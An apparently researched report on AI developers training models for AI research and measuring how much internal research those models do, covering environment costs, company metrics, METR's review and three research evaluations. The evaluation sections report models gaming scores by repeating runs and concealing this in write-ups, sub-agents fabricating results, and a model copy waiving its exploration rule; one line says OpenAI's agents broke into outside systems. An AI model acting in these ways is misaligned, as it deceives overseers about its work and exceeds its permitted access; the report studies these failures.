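Anthropic advertises jobs on two teams. *Research Engineer, Universes* is for a team that aims to train models on long, difficult tasks in highly realistic settings, where they have to deal with ambiguity and interruptions and use judgement. These skills would help in a research project that lasts for weeks, but they would help a lawyer or a project manager just as much. *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling* is for a team that aims to improve the company's public models for new industries and uses. That team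 also manages outside suppliers and checks what they deliver for reward hacking.

| Advertisement | What the environments should teach | AI research as a stated target |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Model, machine learning | The work of an engineer or researcher at a leading AI developer | Yes |
| Preference Model, kernels | Fast low-level code for many kinds of hardware | Only in the description of the company |
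| Preference Model, software | Software engineering that requires judgement | Only in the description of the company |
| OpenAI, Frontier Evals & Environments | Coding, computer use, long tasks and other agent skills | No |
| Anthropic, Universes | Long tasks in realistic settings | No |
| Anthropic, Environment Scaling | Skills for new industries and uses | No |

The last three rows are weak evidence that the developers don't train for research skill, because each advertisement describes only one job. A developer may leave research environments to another team or prefer not to mention them. OpenAI has publicly set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it clearly wants the skill.

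### What environments cost

The best public information on prices comes from interviews Barber and Denain published in early 2026. They spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine more. All 18 are anonymous and some sell environments, but several independently gave similar figures.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
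| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

At these prices, a $500,000 contract pays for between 250 and 2,500 tasks, if none of the money goes to building the environment itself. Selling exclusive rights is a good deal for a small supplier, which would otherwise have to sell the same tasks to four or five customers to earn as much. Exclusivity also keeps the tasks from the buyer's competitors, so a developer that buys exclusive rights to the best research environments may end up with models that are better at research than its competitors'.

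Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize, a start-up that builds software-engineering environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation per task. If so, a cheap but faulty task would waste far more than its price. Mechanize benefits from this argument because it gives developers a reason to pay more for good tasks.

The balance between building and running costs is probably different for research tasks than for office tasks. An office environment needs a convincing copy of commercial software, but each attempt at a task may need little computation beyond the model's own. A research environment can use free software such as Python and PyTorch, but each attempt may occupy a GPU for an hour. If a GPU costs $2.50 an hour, $2,400 pays for 960 hours, which is enough for 15 comparisons of 64 one-hour attempts each, with nothing left for running the language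 model itself.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain cite this report and point out that developers still spend far more on computation. They put OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development in 2026 at about $19 billion. As they cite it, the report doesn't break down the $1 billion under discussion by coding, office work and research.

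Even a small part of such a budget could pay for a large research programme. Zhou's team at Meta trained its machine-learning engineering agents on 848 tasks. A thousand tasks at $2,000 each would cost $2 million, about as much as a supplier might earn from one or two large quarterly contracts. Spending ten times Mechanize's estimate on computation for each task would bring the total to $26 million, or about 0.14% of OpenAI's projected $19 billion.

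A lack of money is therefore unlikely to prevent a leading developer from training models to do AI research. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to maintain quality while producing more tasks. One founder said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard.

### Demand for office work and coding

A developer can afford research environments, but most of the known demand is for other kinds. Barber and Denain found that mathematics and coding tasks were the most plentiful and office work was a major growth area. One founder predicted that office tasks would "explode this year", because AI developers favour work that is valuable and easy to measure.

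In March 2026, Deeptune raised $43 million for environments that simulate the office work of accountants, customer-support staff and engineers who keep software running, according to Fortune (2026). Andreessen Horowitz led this round as well as Preference Model's, which was little more than a third of the size. Deeptune was at a later stage of funding, so the difference in size doesn't measure how much the firm values each kind of environment.

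Kourabi and Patel also found that demand was highest for coding. They believe that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT agent, and that Anthropic was expanding from coding into computer use and biology. Their only clear evidence of demand for AI research is that Google DeepMind researchers were interested in coding and computer use, "particularly ML related environments and tasks". They don't say how large these purchases were or where the information came from.

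Later evidence on the mix is limited. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, from autumn 2026, estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars of data to Chinese AI developers, some of it as environments. It lists coding, cybersecurity, finance, law and biology as examples of the skills these environments teach. The list doesn't include AI research, but it is incomplete and gives no figures by field.

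Sales of environments to AI developers probably understate how much developers train models to do research, because AI research is the field where they least need outside help. A developer that wants accounting tasks has to find accountants, but it already employs hundreds of AI researchers. Barber and Denain mention this expertise as one reason to build environments in-house. Developers also want to avoid suppliers' profit margins and keep their training priorities secret, and one founder had seen "substantially more in-housing" recently. Building in-house is expensive, as Anthropic offers engineers on its Universes team $500,000 to $850,000 a year. But a developer that considered research skill a decisive advantage would have good reason to pay its own staff to build the environments and to keep the work secret.

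Coding environments may also contribute to research skill. Barber and Denain describe a move from environments where a model fixes a single bug towards ones that simulate a programmer's whole workplace, with a code repository, a task tracker and an editor. A model that practises in such a workplace learns much of what it needs to maintain training code. Kernel tasks could count as either coding or research, so two developers with identical training could report different mixes of coding and research tasks.

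### The share of training that goes to research

Neither the two industry studies nor the job pages give the share of training that developers devote to AI research. Preference Model's advertisements show that a supplier is trying to build this skill, and its claim to have several leading customers suggests that they want it, though they may use its environments for only a tiny part of their training.

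A published share would also need careful reading, because it could refer to tasks, attempts or computation. If a fraction *q* of tasks are research tasks, each task gets the same number of attempts, and a research attempt takes *t* times as much computation as any other, then

research share of computation = *qt* ÷ (*qt* + 1 − *q*).

Suppose 1% of tasks are research tasks, and each attempt at one takes 60 times as much computation as an attempt at any other task. Research then accounts for 1% of the attempts and about 38% of the computation. A developer could truthfully describe this training as almost entirely about other things or as heavily focused on research, depending on which figure it used.

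Developers sometimes publish how many tasks they train a model on. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. To work out what share of training these tasks made up, an outsider would also need to know how many attempts the model made at each task, how long the attempts took and what other tasks it was trained on.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could reveal more about spending. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #193*, quotes from a revised version of its S-1, which American companies file before such a sale. An S-1 contains audited accounts, which may show how much a company pays for training data. It need not show which skills the company trains, so the most useful public evidence may be what developers report about their models' work on the developers' own research.

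## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research work

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their own AI research their models do. The figures come from real projects, where instructions are often vague and nobody has prepared a grader, so they cover work that benchmarks miss. But each company chooses what to measure, and an AI model usually judges the results.

### OpenAI's research intern

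In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal by its own measurements, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system could meet it by completing such tasks only some of the time.

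Much of the September report concerns how heavily researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November), gives an October median of about $2,400 a day, with the top tenth of users at $23,000 or more. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as many.

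OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. In August, the researchers who ran experiments averaged more per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments noticed that fewer people were coming, and one team stopped holding them.

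These figures show that researchers find the agents worth using. They are weaker evidence of how much useful work the agents do, because an agent that fails for hours can use as much computation as one that succeeds.

### How OpenAI measures success

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' coding sessions and look for evidence of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

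Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. Suppose that 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear. The reported success rate is 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Errors in the time estimates also affect the results, because a task that the classifier puts in the wrong group changes the success rate of both groups.

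Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that AI agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

The September report also counted successes in which people had helped. In the six months it covered, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was also true in March, a success rate of 13% without help would correspond to more than 26% when successes with help are included. An intervention could be a one-line correction or a new plan, so the number of interventions doesn't show how much of the work the person did.

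OpenAI's agents do much worse on these tasks than benchmarks would suggest. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes it half the time. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In October, OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI staff gave them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them, and that real work is messier. He also finds that, from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

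The comparison is inexact because METR's figure is for a different company's model and OpenAI's researchers don't give agents a random sample of their work. They may keep easy tasks for themselves, or give agents tasks that are unlikely to succeed but take little effort to try. Either habit would lower the success rate.

### Differences between activities

The November report also gives success rates by activity. The table adds figures for technical questions and for building environments from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and TechRadar's August to October figures for three whole phases of research.

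| Activity | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (whole phase) | 69% |
| Analysis (whole phase) | 58% |
| Building (whole phase) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving models | 25% |

OpenAI's agents did better at communication and analysis than at building, and their results for monitoring and launching runs, which both belong to the running phase, are 44 points apart. If models simply improved most at work that a program can grade, they should have done best at building and running experiments.

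Part of the reason may be that the activities have different standards for success. A status update succeeds if it satisfies the reader, while serving code has to work for many users at once without slowing down. The activities probably also differ in length. Watching a run and reporting a fault may take a person minutes at a time, whereas a change to the serving system can take days. The table therefore can't show which skill the models have learned best, though it does show that a task can be easy to grade and still hard to do.

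The 29% for building environments matters for how quickly developers can expand training in AI research. An agent that built good environments could supply tasks for training the next model, and developers would depend less on suppliers and their own engineers. The tasks GPT-5 generated for *ML-AutoResearch* only had to run and return a number, but an environment for a large training run also has to resist cheating and measure the right thing.

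The overall trend is also harder to interpret because success rates differ between activities, so the average rises if researchers delegate more of what agents already do well. Suppose agents did only two kinds of task, monitoring runs with a 79% success rate and writing serving code with a 25% success rate. If monitoring grew from 10% to 30% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 41% without any improvement in the agents.

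OpenAI warns that part of its reported gains may come from changes in what researchers delegate. This is plausible because its September report shows that agents' output grew notably between January and August in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two activities at the top of the table. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but the mix of tasks can still change within a group.

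Researchers still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI asked staff where the central ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had come from. Those working on post-training and safety said people had come up with all of them. Some who worked on pre-training, the initial training on text, had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had contributed important insights. Another thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

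### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic has given each new model the same test for more than a year. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

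If the original program took an hour, Opus 4's version would take 20 minutes, the researcher's 15 minutes and Mythos Preview's 69 seconds. Most of the time saved comes from the first few changes, so the gap between the models looks larger in multiples than in minutes. The multiples are still a reasonable measure of skill, because each doubling of speed is usually harder to find than the last.

Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as an estimate for real training. The result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and this code left a great deal. By contrast, people had already refined the NanoGPT speedrun program so much that METR's agents gained very little. Experts have given code for large training runs similar attention, so gains there are probably closer to those in the speedrun.

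Anthropic considers comparisons on the same code more informative, both between models and with a person. The comparison between models is stronger, because the human figure is for one working day and a researcher with a month might do far better than 4. A fuller comparison would also include the cost of the experiments Claude ran.

The test covers only one part of research, because somebody else wrote the starting code, chose speed as the goal and decided what counts as correct. It is very similar to the kernel and speedrun tasks that other groups have used for reinforcement learning, and Anthropic could easily generate hundreds of variants to train on. Such training could explain the rise from 3 to 52, but so could general progress in the models' programming ability.

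### Less clearly defined work at Anthropic

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds in its employees' coding sessions. A second Claude model classifies a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

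Anthropic's figure measures something different from OpenAI's 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, although it looks much better. Anthropic sorts sessions by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they take, and an open-ended question can take an hour or a week. The judges also differ, and a judge from the same model family as the agent may miss the same errors.

In one successful session, Claude investigated why a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect two to three days.

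To study judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

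Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly, so a win rate of 64% doesn't mean Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more meaningful, although with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

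Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a whole research project, which was to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

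### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human participation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the middle of the scale works as follows:

- At AL3, "collaborates", the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
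- At AL4, "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, so even when Claude leads, a person still decides that the task is worth doing, writes the prompt, supervises the work, and may have to finish what Claude can't.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models rated the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The models could overrate Claude's contribution, or might miss human effort that nobody wrote down, such as a conversation in which people decided how to approach a problem. People could check the ratings by rating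 a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

The index can also rise quickly without a sudden leap in ability, because it measures how much work crosses a threshold. Suppose Claude's ability across tasks follows a bell curve. Going from 1% to 26% above the threshold requires a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations. A second shift of the same size would take the index to about 85%, and a third would add less than 15 points. The steep rise since February is therefore a poor guide to how fast Claude is improving.

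### Whether the pace of development has doubled

Five days after publishing the index, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, in a section on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Anthropic's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development".

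To meet that standard, AI must cause a lasting doubling in the speed of progress. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without meeting that standard. Even if the 26% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, people would need 74% of their former time, which makes them only about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other tasks would increase the speedup, while time spent checking Claude's work would reduce it.

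Newer estimates are closer to the threshold. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week review, for which Anthropic shared internal data and let METR interview staff. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the system card's because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

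METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. On that estimate, AI raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times its earlier level, which is below Anthropic's threshold. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the lower and upper ends of the confidence interval. METR's review is therefore compatible with Anthropic's September finding, but it doesn't rule out that AI has already doubled the pace.

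The benchmarks may also exaggerate progress. METR points out that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index measures tasks that are easy to check. If a developer trains mainly on tasks that a program can grade, an index of such tasks will rise faster than the model's general ability.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, employees answering informal Slack polls gave figures of up to 12 times for the newest internal model. METR treats the Slack answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report for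 its small sample, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to them.

Anthropic's code statistics are more objective but harder to interpret. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

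Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that if coding took half of an engineer's time and every project needed the same amount of code as before, instant coding could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code, because the other work would still take as long. An eightfold rise means that other work has become faster too, or that engineers now write more code for each useful result. Anthropic's examples include exploratory tools and clean-up work that people had put off for years, so at least some of the extra code went to projects that previously weren't worth the effort.

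### What could explain the improvements

The companies may have trained their models on AI research tasks. Suppliers like Preference Model build environments for such training, and CUDA Agent's gains in kernel writing show that it can have large effects.

General improvement is an equally good explanation. Anthropic's essay describes fast progress on fixing open-source bugs, on reproducing published results and on METR's time horizon. A model that is better at reading code, finding faults and keeping track of a long task will be better at research engineering even if it has never practised it. The two explanations also overlap, since coding environments teach some of the same skills as research environments.

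Better tools can raise success rates without changing the model, as *TrainExplorer* did on PostTrainBench. At OpenAI, access to internal documentation or the system that launches experiments could make an impossible task routine.

More computation for each task has a similar effect. If an agent succeeds on 23% of tasks and each attempt is independent, at least one of two attempts succeeds 41% of the time, and at least one of three succeeds 54% of the time. An agent that can recognise the successful attempt, for instance by running tests, could double its success rate with the same weights. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. But OpenAI's median researcher used about four times as much agent computation in October as in mid-August, so some of the rise could have come from longer or repeated attempts.

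Working habits have also changed. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers sometimes ran at least four agents at once. People who do this every day learn how to describe a task, when to step in and what not to delegate, all of which raises the measured success rate.

In Anthropic's training-code task, the starting code and the goal stay the same, so changes in delegation can't explain the rise from 3 to 52. The remaining explanations are better models and possibly better tools or more computation per attempt. The task is therefore the best evidence from either company that the models themselves have improved at research engineering, though it doesn't show whether the improvement came from targeted training or general progress.

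METR's review narrows the possible causes of a different trend, the faster improvement of Anthropic's models. METR is confident that growth in training computation did not speed up, so training computation can't explain why benchmark scores began to rise faster. The finding doesn't apply to the computation that agents use while they work, the kind that could raise success rates on a researcher's task.

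OpenAI could use its existing records to separate several of the causes. It could take a random sample of tasks from March, restore the code as it was then, and give the tasks to the March and October models with the same tools and compute limit. Any difference in results would then come from the models. To measure how much research training contributed, OpenAI would also have to compare two versions of one model, one trained with research environments and one without. That experiment is expensive for a large model, but a developer deciding how much to spend on such environments has good reason to run it on a smaller one.

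### What the companies disclose about their training

OpenAI openly aims to build an automated AI researcher, but it does not say in its September report whether it trains models on research tasks. The report discusses computation for reinforcement learning because OpenAI paused some training over the summer after its agents had broken into outside systems, but it gives the figures by model rather than by kind of task. Anthropic's essay also has no information on research environments, and presents the training-code task only as a test.

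Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders see its data, but not in publishing it. It gave METR information about training and computation, and results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

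Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give others a roadmap. He also promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its pace.

Anthropic's silence is not evidence that research environments were an important cause of its progress. It would have reason to keep any important cause secret, whether that was research environments, a new training algorithm or a better source of data.

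## Tests of research that has no simple score

People at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Most benchmarks don't test this judgement, because they give the agent a fixed task and a number to improve. Three studies from July to October 2026 left more of the decisions to the agent. In two of them, the agents' work fell far short of human research. In the third, TasteVal, the best model did better than human experts.

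### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report early results. The human method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the SDPO paper, were each told to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments and write up the work itself.

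Epoch AI reports each result as a share of the human gain:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline score).

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, a method that scored 53.5 would have 35% of the gain.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, 35% on the most generous reading. But its method made training much slower, so Owen and Bye also compared the two methods after similar amounts of time. Sol's share was 15% when counting only the parts of its work that fell within the task, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

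Fable 5 claimed an improvement that was only noise. Training involves random choices, so identical runs end with slightly different scores. When the two agents struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight identical runs is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a useless method can look like a small improvement.

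The transcripts show that both models recognised this and did it anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye excluded these gains for both models, which left Fable 5 with no improvement. Owen and Bye consider the repeats likely reward hacking, but can't tell how far the models intended to cheat. Prime Intellect's rules for the optimiser speedrun, described earlier, make this trick much harder.

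The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where a model's reasoning showed that it had started from that work. This makes the agents less useful as researchers, because a person has to check every result before using it.

The training data for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 probably included the SDPO paper, so their results show how well they can carry out a known idea. Astra scored higher than any other model, using a method based on a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the paper's score, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Thinking of the idea was therefore not the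 agents' only difficulty.

The standard is demanding. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and researchers also try many ideas that fail. Most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours might not match it either. Giving several teams the same task and budget would show what share of SDPO's gain a typical team achieves. Epoch AI has used only one method so far and plans to repeat the test with more. It needs a new method for each generation of models, because newer models may have been trained on the paper describing the old one.

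### Shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses expert readers instead of a score, in a method called shadow evaluation. The team took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent without access to the original paper did the research and wrote its own paper. The original authors then graded it as they would a conference submission.

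Anonymous peer review would be a weaker test. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted.

One question was about the structure of chatbots' personalities and how well people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns of changes in the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 for its own use of Claude. Each also had a separate GPU budget, which was $500 for the personality question and $100 for the detector.

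| | Personality paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Spent on model use | $1,130 | $1,235 |
| Spent on GPUs | $392 | $69 |

The agents handled the engineering better than most of the team had expected. They repaired broken GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments, compiled complete papers and resolved every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers also found the literature reviews impressive and a few minor findings interesting.

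The agents failed mainly because they gave up on good ideas too early. They started with hypotheses much like the original authors' own, but rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. If a small experiment has a 30% chance of detecting that a good idea is right, an agent that drops ideas after one negative result will discard 70% of its good ones. Both agents tried their most ambitious idea first, so rejecting ideas too early left them with their weakest ones.

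The personality agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues had asked for 48 hours of exploration but allowed a second copy of the model to waive the rule, and the copy did so at the first request. The detector agent tested six statistics and found none useful. It concluded that nothing inside the model could serve as a warning signal, which the expert reviewer called "a huge leap".

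An AI reviewer had made the same objection to the detector paper. The agents could request reviews from another copy of Claude and from outside tools, and these reviews identified many of the faults the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same data and methods. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unused, although the reviews they had requested still recommended rejection. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

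Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with claims that would have attracted more attention, but withdrew them when the evidence did not support them. Copies of the model working under the main agent made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The results may differ from InnovationEval's because a paper has no single number to inflate, or because the model was different.

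Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. No researcher attempted the questions in six days with the same budget, so the test doesn't show how much a person would have achieved. The low grades are still fairly convincing, because the reviewers identified specific faults and the AI reviewers noticed many of them too.

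The team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, and saw nearly all the same failures. So the results don't depend entirely on OpenClaw, although both programs are general-purpose tools. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a report by Nature's publisher, mentions an expert who thinks stricter controls would fix some of the problems. A program could enforce a page limit or 48 hours of exploration, but it would be much harder to write a rule for when six failed statistics justify a general conclusion.

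In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that their known position in the debate on recursive self-improvement could have influenced the work. They doubt that progress on verifiable tasks alone will lead to explosive AI progress. In later rounds, they want to include more papers, newer models, and core team members who disagree with them.

### TasteVal

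Researchers often use "taste" for the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures only the last two, which it calls experimental research taste. Its eight tasks include fine-tuning models, choosing pre-training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that models can't learn the answers in training.

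The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the results. The Researcher then plans the next experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a better programmer. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. The Researcher sees its score on validation data after each submission, but its final score comes from a hidden test set.

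Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to the tasks. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting the task. They used the same Coder and budgets as the models, but had no AI help with planning experiments or interpreting results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

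The main measure is

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs ÷ GPU-hours the model needs to reach the same score.

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach their final score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model never reaches that score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. A model that needed all 40 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 10 would have a multiplier of 0.25.

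Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average. On the seven tasks that both models attempted, Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.25 and Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68. Fable 5.1's interval was 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be worse than the experts. Both models refused the eighth task.

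With a multiplier of 2.3, a model's final results may be only slightly better than the expert's. Suppose the expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1 after 40, because improvements get harder to find. A model whose scores are always about 5% higher would reach 1 after 20 hours, so its multiplier would be 2, although its final result would be only about 5% better.

This may explain why TasteVal's two measures show such different trends. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. Final performance, measured on a scale from a deliberately weak solution to the expert's result, has doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. The models may be getting much faster at reaching the level of a good expert, while their final performance improves at about the same rate as before.

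The multiplier for the newest models is also indirect. Compared directly with an expert, a model would get no credit for exceeding the expert's final score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date. For Opus 5.5, that reference is Claude Opus 5, and they convert the result using Opus 5's comparison with the experts. The small number of tasks and the two-step calculation both add uncertainty, which the wide interval partly reflects.

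The comparison with people is otherwise unusually fair. Experts and models had the same equipment, and the human baseline is the best attempt at each task, while the model's result is an average over its runs. However, a Claude Coder may understand another Claude model's descriptions better than a person's, which would bias the comparison in the model's favor.

### Why the results differ

The tests differ most in what the agent has to decide and how soon it learns that it was wrong.

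| | InnovationEval | Shadow evaluations | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the agent | Method, code, experiments, write-up | Hypotheses, data, standard of evidence, code, paper | Choice and interpretation of experiments |
| Feedback during the work | Results of its own training runs | AI reviews that disagreed with each other | A score after each submission |
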